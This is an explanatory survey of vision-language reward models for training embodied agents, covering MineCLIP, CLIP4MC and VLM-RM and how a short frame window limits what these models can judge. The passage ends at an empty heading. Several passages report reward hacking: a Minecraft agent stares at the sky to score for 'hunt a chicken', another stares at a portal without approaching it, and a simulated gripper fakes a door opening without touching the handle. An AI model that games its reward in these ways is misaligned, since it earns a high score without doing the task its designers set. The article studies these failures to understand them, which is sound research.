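# Limited temporal context in vision-language reward models for embodied agents

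## What is a vision-language reward model, and how much of an episode does it see?

A vision-language reward model takes images or video and a written instruction, and returns a score that a learning algorithm uses as a reward. Researchers use these models to train embodied agents, which are robots and simulated characters that perceive a physical or virtual world through a camera and act in it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for robots, most of them from 2025 or 2026.

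Many of these models have limited temporal context. They score each moment of an attempt from one camera frame, a pair of frames, or a short run of recent frames lasting perhaps a second, though the tasks can take minutes. Earlier events can affect the score only if they left a visible trace in those frames.

### Reinforcement learning and hand-written rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame, and chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that usually takes the form of a neural network. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward. One attempt at the task, from start to end, is an episode. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

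R = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) set γ to 0.99 in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The reward defines success for the algorithm, so if an unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended one, training pushes the policy towards the unwanted behaviour.

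In a game with a score or a winner, the reward is ready to hand. Elsewhere somebody has to write it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, a collection of tasks in the block-building game Minecraft, show what the work involves. Their reward for "milk a cow" is

r_t = 10 · max(d_min,t−1 − d_min,t, 0) + 200 · [milk collected]

where d_min,t is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has reached so far in the episode, and the bracket equals 1 when the agent has the milk and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore earns points each time it beats its own closest approach. The distance comes from a simulated laser sensor that the benchmark does not let agents use. Hunting a cow needed a different formula, because the cow runs away: the researchers added 5 points for each valid hit and reset the closest-approach record after it, so that the agent would keep chasing. It is worth noticing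 that these formulas have a memory. The record d_min summarises the whole episode up to the present step.

This approach does not scale. MineDojo contains more than 3,000 tasks, but Fan and colleagues supply step-by-step rewards for only a small subset because designing them takes so much effort. About half the tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", have no straightforward success test in code. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that physical robots have no simulator to consult, so the reward has to come from observations.

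A model that accepts any instruction and needs only the camera image would remove most of this labour. The researcher could set a new task by writing a sentence.

### Scores from embeddings

Much of the early work builds on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each converts its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that can be treated as a vector in a space of many dimensions. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" point in similar directions.

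The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results gives the cosine.

Contrastive training produces this arrangement. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes the procedure, each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, giving an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training raises the similarities of the true pairs and lowers all the others, both from image to text and from text to image. The only supervision is which text came with which image, so nothing in the procedure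 directly teaches the model how far a task has advanced or what happened before the moment shown.

Baumli and colleagues turned CLIP into a reward in two steps. They first compared the current image with the goal description and with descriptions of other goals, and converted the similarities into a probability:

p = exp(s_goal / τ) / Σ exp(s_i / τ)

Each s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and one description, the sum runs over all the descriptions including the goal, and τ is a temperature that controls how much small differences in similarity affect p. The reward was 1 if p exceeded a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, if the goal scores 0.30, two alternatives score 0.25 and 0.20, and τ is 0.05, then p is about 0.67, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Because p measures how well the goal description fits the image relative to the other descriptions, a different list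 of descriptions would give a different p for the same image.

This reward is crude, but it can work. Baumli and colleagues trained agents on it alone, in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. They also logged the true reward, which rose along with the model's estimate but stayed below it.

### Scores from generative models

A generative vision-language model, the kind behind chat assistants that accept pictures, produces text, so a researcher can show it frames and ask for a written judgment. Liang and colleagues queried seven such models in two ways. In a sequence query, the model received a whole video at one frame per second, in order, and returned a completion value from 0 to 100 for each frame. In a pair query, it received two neighbouring frames, labelled as before and after, and answered +1 if the second was closer to satisfying the instruction and −1 if it was further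 away. Other methods use the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer word instead of a written answer, or train a model on robot videos to output a progress number directly.

The two kinds of score differ in how the model combines image and text. An embedding model such as CLIP compresses each separately, and the score is the angle between the resulting vectors. A generative model processes the frames and instruction together, and its prompt can also contain rules. Liang and colleagues' sequence prompt, for example, includes the rules that undoing an achieved condition can reduce the score and that elapsed time does not establish completion. With an embedding model, such rules could only go in the description itself. However, a generative model produces its score as text, so a "70" is not guaranteed to mean the same amount of progress in two different videos.

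Generative models also need more computation for longer inputs. A sequence query in that study used a median of 8,800 to 17,500 tokens (the small units a model divides its input into), depending on the model. Jiang and colleagues trained each Minecraft agent for a million steps. At 8,800 tokens per query, querying the model at every step would use 8.8 billion tokens per agent. This is a practical reason to keep the input short.

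### Partial observability and the reward formula

A camera rarely shows everything that matters to a task. This situation is known as partial observability, and a relevant fact that is not visible in the current frames is hidden state. Jiang and colleagues build it into their description of the problem. At step t the world has a full state s_t, but the agent receives only a partial observation o_t, and its reward is

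r_t = Φ(V_t, G)

The reward model Φ maps a written instruction G and a series of observations V_t to a single number. V_t is "the fixed-length sequence of observations till t", so if the length is k frames, V_t = (o_{t−k+1}, …, o_t). These frames are the window, and they cover the end of the history, which is everything the agent has observed and done since the episode began. MineDojo's coded success tests instead take the full state s_t as input.

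The policy can receive more information than the reward model that scores it. In the system of Jiang and colleagues, the policy network includes a recurrent unit, which carries information forward from step to step, and it also receives the agent's position and the types of the blocks around it. Their reward model, CLIP4MC, and its predecessor, MineCLIP, each receive sixteen frames and a sentence. MineDojo's simulator can report the contents of the agent's 36 inventory slots, but as a data field separate from the image.

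Suppose an agent is instructed to "put the diamond in the chest" and starts with a diamond in an inventory slot that the normal game view does not show. In one episode, it opens the chest, moves the diamond inside and closes the lid. In another, it opens and closes the chest but keeps the diamond in the hidden slot. The episodes end in different task states, meaning that different conditions named in the instruction hold, but the last second of video shows the same closed chest from the same spot. A reward model that receives only that second returns the same score for the success and the failure. Frames from when the chest was open might distinguish the episodes, and the inventory data certainly would, but the model receives neither.

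A vision-language reward model may receive only part of an episode, but a reward model for a chat assistant normally receives the whole conversation: the question, any earlier turns and the complete reply. It therefore has the full text it is judging, including the opening of the reply when it scores the ending. However, a very long conversation may not fit in the input, and the text alone cannot establish whether a factual claim in it is true.

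### From one frame to several cameras

A short window is one design among several. The table sets out the main possibilities, with a system that uses each.

| Input | Contents of one query | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | The current image | Large Reward Models, in its progress version, gives a number from 0 to 1 for a single image (Liang and colleagues) |
| Two frames | An earlier and a later image | VLAC scores the change between neighbouring frames and adds the changes up (Liang and colleagues) |
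| Sliding window | A fixed number of the most recent frames | CLIP4MC takes the latest sixteen (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Everything so far | Frames from the start up to the current moment | Flora-Rewarder, in a benchmark run, scored the video up to each second as if it were a complete episode (Liang and colleagues) |
| Whole finished episode | Frames from start to end | RoboReward grades an episode from 1 to 5 (Liang and colleagues) |
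| Several cameras | Simultaneous images from different positions | Robo-ValueRL takes three views (Liang and colleagues) |

In the diamond example, a single frame of the closed chest is no help. Two frames help only if the designer picks an earlier frame that shows something relevant, and a sliding window loses the open chest after enough new frames. An input that covers everything so far can retain the open chest. So can the whole finished episode, where later frames can also clarify earlier ones. However, a single grade at the end comes too late to stop a failing attempt and gives the learning algorithm little indication of which step caused the result.

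Extra cameras show more of the scene at each moment, but they don't extend the period of time the view covers. In one recording from Liang and colleagues, which is similar to the chest example, a robot puts a bottle opener away in a drawer and shuts it. The wrist camera shows only the front of the drawer and misses the moment when the opener goes in, while a second camera in front of the robot captures the whole sequence. Once the chest's lid is shut, a second camera wouldn't show the diamond unless it were mounted inside the chest.

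The time an input covers depends on the spacing of its frames as well as their number. At 20 frames per second, 16 consecutive frames cover 0.8 seconds. If the frames are taken one second apart, they cover about 16 seconds but can miss brief events. To train CLIP4MC, Jiang and colleagues take 16 equally spaced frames from each 16-second, 80-frame clip, or about one per second. When the trained model scores an agent, its input is instead the latest 16 frames.

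A reward model given a whole video may see few of its frames for the same reason. Robometer, another robot reward model in the survey, took eight evenly spaced frames from each video when Liang and colleagues tested it. In a two-minute recording, those frames are about 17 seconds apart, long enough for an agent to open and close a chest between them. The Minecraft episodes of Jiang and colleagues last 200 or 500 steps, depending on the task, so a window of the latest sixteen frames covers 8 per cent of the shorter episodes and about 3 per cent of the longer ones.

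## How does MineCLIP turn sixteen frames into a reward?

Fan and colleagues published the reward model MineCLIP alongside MineDojo in 2022. It extends CLIP from single images to sixteen-frame videos and rewards the agent when its latest frames match the written instruction. Other researchers later reused and modified the model, so the sixteen-frame window stayed in use after the original experiments.

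### Training on narrated gameplay

Minecraft players on YouTube often describe what they are doing as they play. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 of these videos, about 33 years of footage, and used the time-stamped transcripts as rough captions. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items in the game and cut out a passage of 16 to 77 tokens around each match. They then centred a video clip of 8 to 16 seconds on a random moment in the passage. This gave them 640,000 pairs of clip and text. The text and video in a pair do not always match, because a player may talk about sheep while digging a tunnel.

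MineCLIP takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a clip and passes each one separately through CLIP's image encoder, which outputs 512 numbers per frame. A temporal aggregator combines the sixteen lists of numbers into one, and two small extra layers turn the result into the video's embedding. CLIP's text encoder encodes the transcript. The researchers trained the aggregator, the extra layers and the last two layers of each encoder, and left the rest of CLIP's weights unchanged.

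Because the image encoder processes every frame on its own, information about order can enter only through the aggregator. Fan and colleagues built two versions of it. Average pooling adds up the sixteen lists entry by entry and divides by 16:

z = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_16) / 16

A sum is the same in any order, so a clip has the same embedding whether it is played forwards or backwards. An agent that lays a carpet and an agent that picks one up could therefore earn the same score. The alternative is a two-layer transformer, where each layer updates the numbers for every frame with a weighted mixture of the numbers for all the frames. This version is slower, but it can represent the order of events.

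The training objective is CLIP's contrastive loss, with video clips in place of photographs. For a clip with embedding v, whose own transcript has embedding t⁺, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(v · t⁺ / λ) / Σ_j exp(v · t_j / λ) ]

The sum is over all transcripts in the batch, and λ is a temperature. As in CLIP, a second term matches text to video.

Every transcript in the collection names some Minecraft object. If a clip shows a cow and the competing texts are about spiders, portals and carpets, recognising the cow is usually enough to pick the right text. Working out whether the player is walking towards the cow or away from it, or has already milked it, does little to reduce the loss further. The network can still learn such things, but it seldom needs them to make the loss small.

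### The DIRECT and DELTA rewards

To train an agent, Fan and colleagues feed the trained model the agent's latest sixteen frames at every step. Neighbouring windows share fifteen frames, so the program stores the image encoder's output for each frame and encodes only the newest one. It embeds the instruction once per task.

The match between video and instruction still has to become a number that a learning algorithm can use. As in the reward of Baumli and colleagues, the model compares the window with several descriptions and converts the similarities into probabilities. For "shear a sheep", the alternatives might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". Fan and colleagues call their main formula DIRECT:

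r_t = max(P_G − 1/N_T, 0)

P_G is the probability of the goal description, and N_T is the number of descriptions, including the goal. Random guessing would give the goal a probability of 1/N_T. With four descriptions, this equals 0.25, so a window with P_G = 0.60 earns 0.35. If P_G is 0.20, the difference is negative and the reward is 0. The researchers replaced negative values with zero because they considered estimates below chance too uncertain to use.

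Under DIRECT, an agent can earn the same reward again at the next step without doing anything new. One that holds P_G at 0.60 for 100 steps collects 35 points before discounting. This caused trouble in tasks about objects that stay put, such as finding a nether portal, the gateway to another world in the game. Fan and colleagues found that an agent rewarded with the raw probability could learn to stare at the object and never move closer. Their remedy, DELTA, rewards the change in probability since the previous step:

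r_t = P_G,t − P_G,t−1

If the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the agent receives a reward of 0.20, and if the probability then stays there, the agent receives nothing more. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode sum to the last probability minus the first, because the intermediate values cancel. The agent therefore gains nothing by looking away from the portal and back again, since it loses as much reward looking away as it regains looking back. DELTA extends the temporal context only from sixteen frames to seventeen, because the two windows it compares overlap almost completely.

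DELTA works poorly on tasks involving animals. Fan and colleagues trained agents on four animal tasks with each formula. With DIRECT, the agents milked a cow in 64.5 per cent of episodes and hunted one in 83.5 per cent, against 7.6 and 0 per cent with DELTA. This is probably because the score often drops when the cow wanders off, and DELTA then penalises the agent. The researchers also tried P_G alone, without subtracting the chance level, and success fell to 8.6 and 0 per cent. The network and the window were the same in all three cases, so the choice of formula determined whether the agent learned to hunt.

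The detailed comparison covers only these four tasks. Fan and colleagues report that DELTA worked better for static objects but give no comparable figures. In the main experiments, they used DIRECT for tasks involving animals and monsters, and DELTA for four tasks involving places, holes and carpets.

### How long do sixteen frames last?

A training clip lasts 8 to 16 seconds and contributes sixteen frames, so neighbouring frames are roughly half a second to a second apart. When the model scores an agent, the sixteen frames are consecutive, and the time they cover depends on how fast the simulator runs.

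Minecraft's server updates the world 20 times a second, and *MCU* (2023), a framework for testing Minecraft agents, uses the same frame rate. MineDojo builds on the code of an older platform, MineRL, which also runs at 20 frames per second, according to *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021). That study repeated most actions four times, so its agent chose a new action every 0.2 seconds. The MineDojo simulator's code doesn't repeat actions; each step sends one action and returns one observation. The window therefore lasts the 0.8 seconds worked out earlier, while the clips used in training were 10 to 20 times longer. MineDojo uses a lower rate only to set the step limit for its longest task, defeating the game's final boss, where it converts eight hours of human play into steps at four actions per second. The simulator doesn't slow down to match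 that rate. If it did, sixteen frames would last 4 seconds, which is still only a quarter to a half of a training clip.

A training clip of "shear a sheep" could include the walk across the field, the shearing and the wool on the ground. Most sixteen-frame windows from an agent's episode contain only a fraction of one of these stages. The model learned from frames showing distinct moments but has to score sixteen nearly identical ones, at least when the agent moves smoothly.

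A second mismatch arises because untrained agents choose actions partly at random. In these experiments, a single action could turn the camera by up to 60 degrees. Fan and colleagues observed that the resulting footage was jerky and unlike human gameplay, and that the quality of the reward fell significantly. They added a small penalty for changing the probabilities of actions too abruptly over three steps.

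Taking every tenth to twentieth frame would roughly restore the spacing used in training, but a single sword blow could then fall between two frames. The agents still learned from the 0.8-second window, so the mismatch did not make the reward useless. However, a model trained on sixteen-second clips does not necessarily use sixteen seconds of context when it scores an agent.

### What the trained agents achieved

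Fan and colleagues divided twelve tasks into three groups and trained one agent per group. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each agent for 200 episodes. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the spread across seeds after the ±. The last two columns are for agents trained with a hand-written reward and agents rewarded only for completing the task.

| Task | MineCLIP, transformer | MineCLIP, average pooling | Hand-written reward | Success reward alone |
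|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Combat Spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
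| Combat Pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find Nether Portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | none | none |
| Find Ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | none | none |
| Dig Hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | none | none |
| Lay Carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | none | none |

In the first eight tasks the simulator can check success, and the agents trained with MineCLIP also received a reward for true success. The last column shows the results with that success reward alone. It achieves almost nothing for cows and sheep, because an untrained agent almost never completes the full sequence of finding the animal, approaching it and using a tool by chance. It works much better for spiders, because they approach and attack the agent. MineCLIP's contribution is the improvement over this column, which for Hunt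 Cow is almost all of the 83.5 per cent.

Fan and colleagues describe their transformer version as competitive with the hand-written rewards. Their paired t-test across the eight tasks found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but this is weak evidence that the two are equal. A test on eight pairs with such large spreads would miss a considerable gap, and the hand-written reward did far better on both sheep tasks. Still, MineCLIP had only pictures and a sentence, while the hand-written formulas used simulator data, so coming close on several tasks was a real achievement.

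Neither the transformer nor average pooling, which discards frame order, is better on every task. The transformer version scores 83.5 points higher on Hunt Cow and 58 higher on Milk Cow, but average pooling scores 25 points higher on Combat Zombie and 52 higher on Find Nether Portal. Knowing the order of frames is probably not the transformer's main advantage, since it ought to help with fighting a zombie as well.

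Besides using frame order, the transformer version has additional trainable weights and can give some frames more importance than others. If a cow appears in three of the sixteen frames, average pooling dilutes those three with thirteen frames of grass, while the transformer can learn to emphasise them without using their order. The zero on Hunt Cow is also weak evidence because the transformer version scored zero on that task too when the researchers switched from DIRECT to DELTA or left out the chance level. Many changes to the reward seem to cause complete failure on Hunt Cow. Shuffling the frames in the transformer's window and measuring how much the reward changes would test the effect of order directly.

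The portal result is unstable. A mean of 37.4 with a spread of 40.8 implies that the agent from one seed did well and the agent from another hardly learned. Fan and colleagues later trained a single agent for all twelve tasks by having it imitate successful episodes from the earlier runs. It succeeded on Find Nether Portal 99.1 per cent of the time and on Shear Sheep 73.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.1. Much of the variation in the table probably comes from the learning procedure, not from what the reward model can distinguish.

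None of the twelve tasks requires much memory from the reward model. The experiments left out crafting and inventory management. Once an agent has found or made a hole, a carpet, an ocean or a portal, it remains visible as long as the agent is looking at it. The results therefore support a short window for tasks whose success is visible in the current frame, but provide little evidence about other tasks.

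### MineCLIP as its own judge

The last four tasks in the table are among those MineDojo calls Creative tasks, and the simulator has no success test for them. MineCLIP supplied their entire training reward, and its transformer version also served as the success test for the trained agents. A 97.6 per cent success rate at laying carpet means that 97.6 per cent of episodes scored above a threshold on the kind of measure the agent had been trained to raise.

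Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's success judgements with human labels. For each of the four tasks, human annotators labelled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. The researchers averaged MineCLIP's rewards over each episode, used a clustering algorithm to split the averages into two groups, and set the threshold for success halfway between the group centres. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of declared successes that are real with the share of real successes found. A perfect score is 100. The transformer version scored between 97.4 and 100. Average pooling equalled or beat it on every task, so using the order of frames did not improve recognition of success on these four tasks.

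Agreement was lower on harder material. The researchers also labelled 50 YouTube segments for each of five more tasks. The transformer version scored 95.9 for riding a minecart but 63.7 for building a house, where average pooling scored 37.4.

These checks establish that MineCLIP can separate ordinary successes from ordinary failures on simple tasks, but not that its score remains accurate for an agent trained to maximise it. Training may lead the agent to unusual views that score highly but are missing from the labelled episodes. The agent trained with average pooling did well on Find Nether Portal even though the transformer version was used to judge success, which makes it a little less likely that the agent had merely found a quirk of its own reward model. However, the two versions were trained on the same clips and may share mistakes.

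### CLIP4MC and the size of the cow

While developing CLIP4MC, Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the creature or object named in the instruction is in view, and that this reward depends little on how the agent behaves towards it. An agent chasing a cow gets about the same reward at a distance as within reach. This is what one would expect from a training objective that mostly rewards recognising objects.

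*CLIP4MC* (2023), an early version of the work by Jiang and colleagues, tried to remedy this by representing movement. It stacked pairs of frames taken at different intervals, extracted motion features from each pair and combined them into a separate motion embedding. The version published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024 has no motion embedding. It keeps MineCLIP's architecture, including the sixteen-frame window, and changes only the data and the training.

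The new training method uses the target's size in the frame to estimate progress. In a hunt, the agent has to get close to an animal before it can strike, and a close animal looks large. To measure size without human labels, Jiang and colleagues modified MineCLIP's image encoder to produce an embedding for each small patch of the frame. They then selected the patches that best matched the target's name and drew a box around the largest connected group.

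They first tried giving less weight to training pairs in which the object was small. This failed, because even a lightly weighted pair ends up with a high similarity after enough training. They then decided to corrupt some of the pairs on purpose. With a certain probability, the program swaps the correct clip with a random clip from the batch, so that for this one step the training pushes the true clip and text apart. The probability is

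P_swap = 0.5 · max(1 − s/0.02, 0)

where s is the share of the image that the object's box fills. A creature filling 1 per cent of the image gives a swap probability of 0.25. At 2 per cent or more, the program never swaps. In a frame of 160 by 256 pixels, 2 per cent is a square about 29 pixels wide, so the method affects only objects that look quite small. After training, a distant cow matches "hunt a cow" less well than a near one, and the agent earns more as it approaches.

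Jiang and colleagues trained agents with three reward models: CLIP4MC, the official MineCLIP, and a MineCLIP they retrained on their own cleaned dataset. The agents also received 100 points for success. The table shows success rates in per cent on the four hunting tasks, averaged over four runs, with standard errors.

| Task | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP, retrained | MineCLIP, official |
|---|---|---|---|
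| Hunt a cow | 39.8 ± 2.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 ± 7.2 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 |
| Hunt a pig | 30.6 ± 8.4 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 ± 3.5 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The benefit appears mainly in hunting, as one would expect, since animals flee when struck and the agent must repeatedly catch up with them. All three models gave nearly the same results on milking cows and shearing sheep, and the differences in fights with spiders and zombies were modest.

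To test whether the reward follows size, the researchers recorded 5,000 steps of a cow hunt and compared each reward with the largest size of the cow in the window, on a logarithmic scale that emphasises small values. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for the retrained MineCLIP and 0.62 for the official one. The official model's reward also rose with size to some extent, so the claim that it registers only presence is a little too strong. The researchers measured size with the same patch method that had guided CLIP4MC's training, which probably favours CLIP4MC somewhat.

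An object's size can be measured from the current frame, so CLIP4MC improves what the model extracts from the window without giving it any more of the past. Using size also requires an object that exists before the task begins. Jiang and colleagues expected no improvement on tasks such as digging a hole, because the hole's size can't be measured before the agent digs it.

The two teams' success rates with the official MineCLIP differ greatly. Fan and colleagues reported 83.5 per cent for hunting a cow and 12.1 per cent for shearing a sheep, while Jiang and colleagues obtained 11.6 and 73.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues used longer instructions, a different set of actions and a simpler learning algorithm that did not imitate good past episodes or penalise abrupt changes. A success rate from one such study is a poor guide to how the same reward model will perform in another.

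The agent trained with the official MineCLIP failed at hunting chickens. Jiang and colleagues noticed that it tended to keep looking at the sky, which apparently earned a high score for "hunt a chicken". This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task. The success bonus did not correct it because the agent receives the bonus only after killing a chicken.

The researchers blame the YouTube transcripts. In many of the original pairs the speech does not match the picture, so the model could have learned to associate the word "chicken" with whatever was on screen. To clean the data, they transcribed the audio again with a better speech recogniser, cut clips at changes of scene and kept the half of the candidate clips whose text and video matched best. An agent trained with the retrained MineCLIP behaved sensibly and succeeded in 15.3 per cent of episodes. The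 model's architecture and window were unchanged, which supports the view that the data was at fault and suggests that a longer window alone would not have fixed the official model.

### DECKARD and later uses

Some changes to the reward need no retraining of the model. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, describe DECKARD, an agent that plans how to craft items with the help of a language model and learns by reinforcement to collect the raw materials. Their reward for collecting is

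r_t = 0.005 · max(0, m_t − 21)

where m_t is the average of MineCLIP's raw matching score over the last 50 steps. An average of 25 gives a reward of 0.02. The agent receives it only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode, and it earns 1 point for actually obtaining the item.

The average smooths out brief jumps in the score. It also covers more time than a single score, because each of the 50 scores depends on sixteen frames and together they span 65. At 20 frames per second, that is 3.25 seconds of an episode that can last 50 seconds. The rule about maxima reaches back much further, comparing the present with the best moment since the episode began, so an agent that keeps looking at the same good view soon stops receiving reward. MineDojo's hand-written reward for milking a cow uses the agent's closest approach so far in the same way.

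However, this memory holds only a single number, with no record of which event produced it. The hand-written formula rewards only the improvement on the old record, but in the rule as Nottingham and colleagues write it, each new maximum earns the full amount. An agent whose score rises in many small steps would therefore collect more than one whose score jumps to the same height at once. They used the rule for both their own agent and the baseline trained by reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their experiments how much it helped.

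Researchers have also used MineCLIP to evaluate agents without training them on its rewards. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) uses it to score sixteen consecutive frames at a time, measuring how well agents that learned by copying human players find an ocean and dig a hole. Such reuse is easy because MineDojo's public code includes trained weights for both versions of the model. By 2026, MineCLIP had become a baseline for newer methods. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares its own rewards with those of the transformer version, which still receives the latest sixteen frames and gives a reward of 0 until the first sixteen have arrived.

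## What can be judged from one frame, or from two?

Much of what MineCLIP rewards is visible in a single frame, such as a nearby cow or a carpet on the ground. Several teams have therefore dropped the multi-frame window and scored only the current frame. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) introduces VLM-RM, which does this with an unmodified CLIP. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP receives no further training for the task. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the current frame and a sentence describing the goal.

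### Teaching poses to a simulated humanoid

The main experiment used a humanoid robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Rocamonde and colleagues chose eight poses and described each in a short sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They trained agents for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, and for each pose kept the version with the highest CLIP reward from four runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes per pose and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the steps.

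The robot succeeded in every episode at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of episodes, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The researchers suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP probably failed to distinguish them from it.

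A single-frame reward works well for poses, because a good view of the robot shows whether it is kneeling and how it got there doesn't matter. Even the human evaluation measures success only by counting frames. An agent that reaches the pose and holds it keeps earning reward, as it should. In MineCLIP's portal task, however, the same property led agents to stare from a distance.

Rocamonde and colleagues also checked that the agent was learning from CLIP and not from the length of the episode. In CartPole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode normally ends when the pole falls. An agent would then learn to balance from any constant positive reward, because longer episodes collect more reward. They removed the early ending, and agents still learned to balance the pole.

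Agents trained to kneel with rewards from the largest of four CLIP models succeeded 100 per cent of the time, while those trained with the other three never succeeded. But the rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so the jump in success would have been hard to predict. Success with the largest model also depended on the simulator's appearance. It was 36 per cent with the original colours and camera, 91 per cent with more realistic textures, and 100 per cent once the camera angle was improved as well. All of these versions scored one frame at a time, so the early failures came from how CLIP interpreted the picture.

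### Removing irrelevant differences

An image embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the colour of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to reduce their influence with goal-baseline regularization. The researcher writes a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, in this case "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the image, the goal and this baseline, each scaled to length one, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The reward is

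R = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

Here proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, the double bars denote length, and α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary cosine similarity. When α is 1, only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" affects the reward. Values in between keep part of the differences in other directions, in case some of them matter.

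The correction made CLIP's scores for kneeling agree better with human labels, especially for the smaller models. It also helped in MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, after the researchers added realistic textures. However, it did not fix the poor results for the three humanoid poses, and strong corrections made them worse. All the success rates above come from plain cosine similarity. The baseline is only a sentence, so it adds no information about earlier frames.

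### End states in a house and on a phone

Baumli and colleagues' thresholded CLIP reward also depends on a visible result. The tasks in their simulated house include finding an object, lifting it or placing it near another, and their phone tasks consist of opening a named app. They tested CLIP models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that larger ones classified success more accurately and produced better agents. They saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

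Success is easier to judge from a single frame in this set-up because an episode ends as soon as the reward model classifies it as successful. The agent cannot then undo the result, so the reward model never has to determine whether an object that was once in place is still there.

Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" also worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which tend to describe what a picture shows. *VLM-AR3L* likewise gives CLIP sentences such as "The drawer is opened" instead of commands. This is sensible, but it replaces an action with its result, so some instructions lose part of their meaning.

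### Where one frame fails

A robot opening a drawer and a robot closing it can produce identical frames halfway through, with the drawer 10 centimetres out and the gripper on the handle. A reward model that scores a single frame must then give both robots the same score for "open the drawer", even though one of them is closing it.

The reward can still be useful. If the score rises steadily with the width of the gap, pulling gets a higher reward than pushing, and the learning algorithm can learn the direction from the scores of successive frames. The same is true of picking up a cup or putting it down, if the instruction only specifies where the cup ends up. But if the task is to pick the cup up and put it back, the final frame may look exactly like the first, in which case a robot that never moved gets the full score.

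Counting is harder still, because pressing a doorbell twice leaves the same scene as pressing it once. A condition such as "without spilling" also applies to the whole episode, though evidence of a spill sometimes remains. In the simulated task Pass Water, the agent must move a glass to a target without spilling. The task's hand-written reward in *VLM-AR3L* subtracts points for the share of the water outside the glass. Spilled water stays spilled in this simulator, so the current state is enough to detect a spill. In a real kitchen, the water could run down the sink or a robot could wipe it up, and the last frame would show a dry counter.

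Some single-frame failures come from poor image recognition rather than missing temporal context. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a CLIP-style reward to train a simulated arm to open a door. The gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, but never touched the handle. A better image model could have detected from the same frame that the door was still shut. In the drawer example, by contrast, no improvement in image recognition would help.

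### Comparing the current frame with the first

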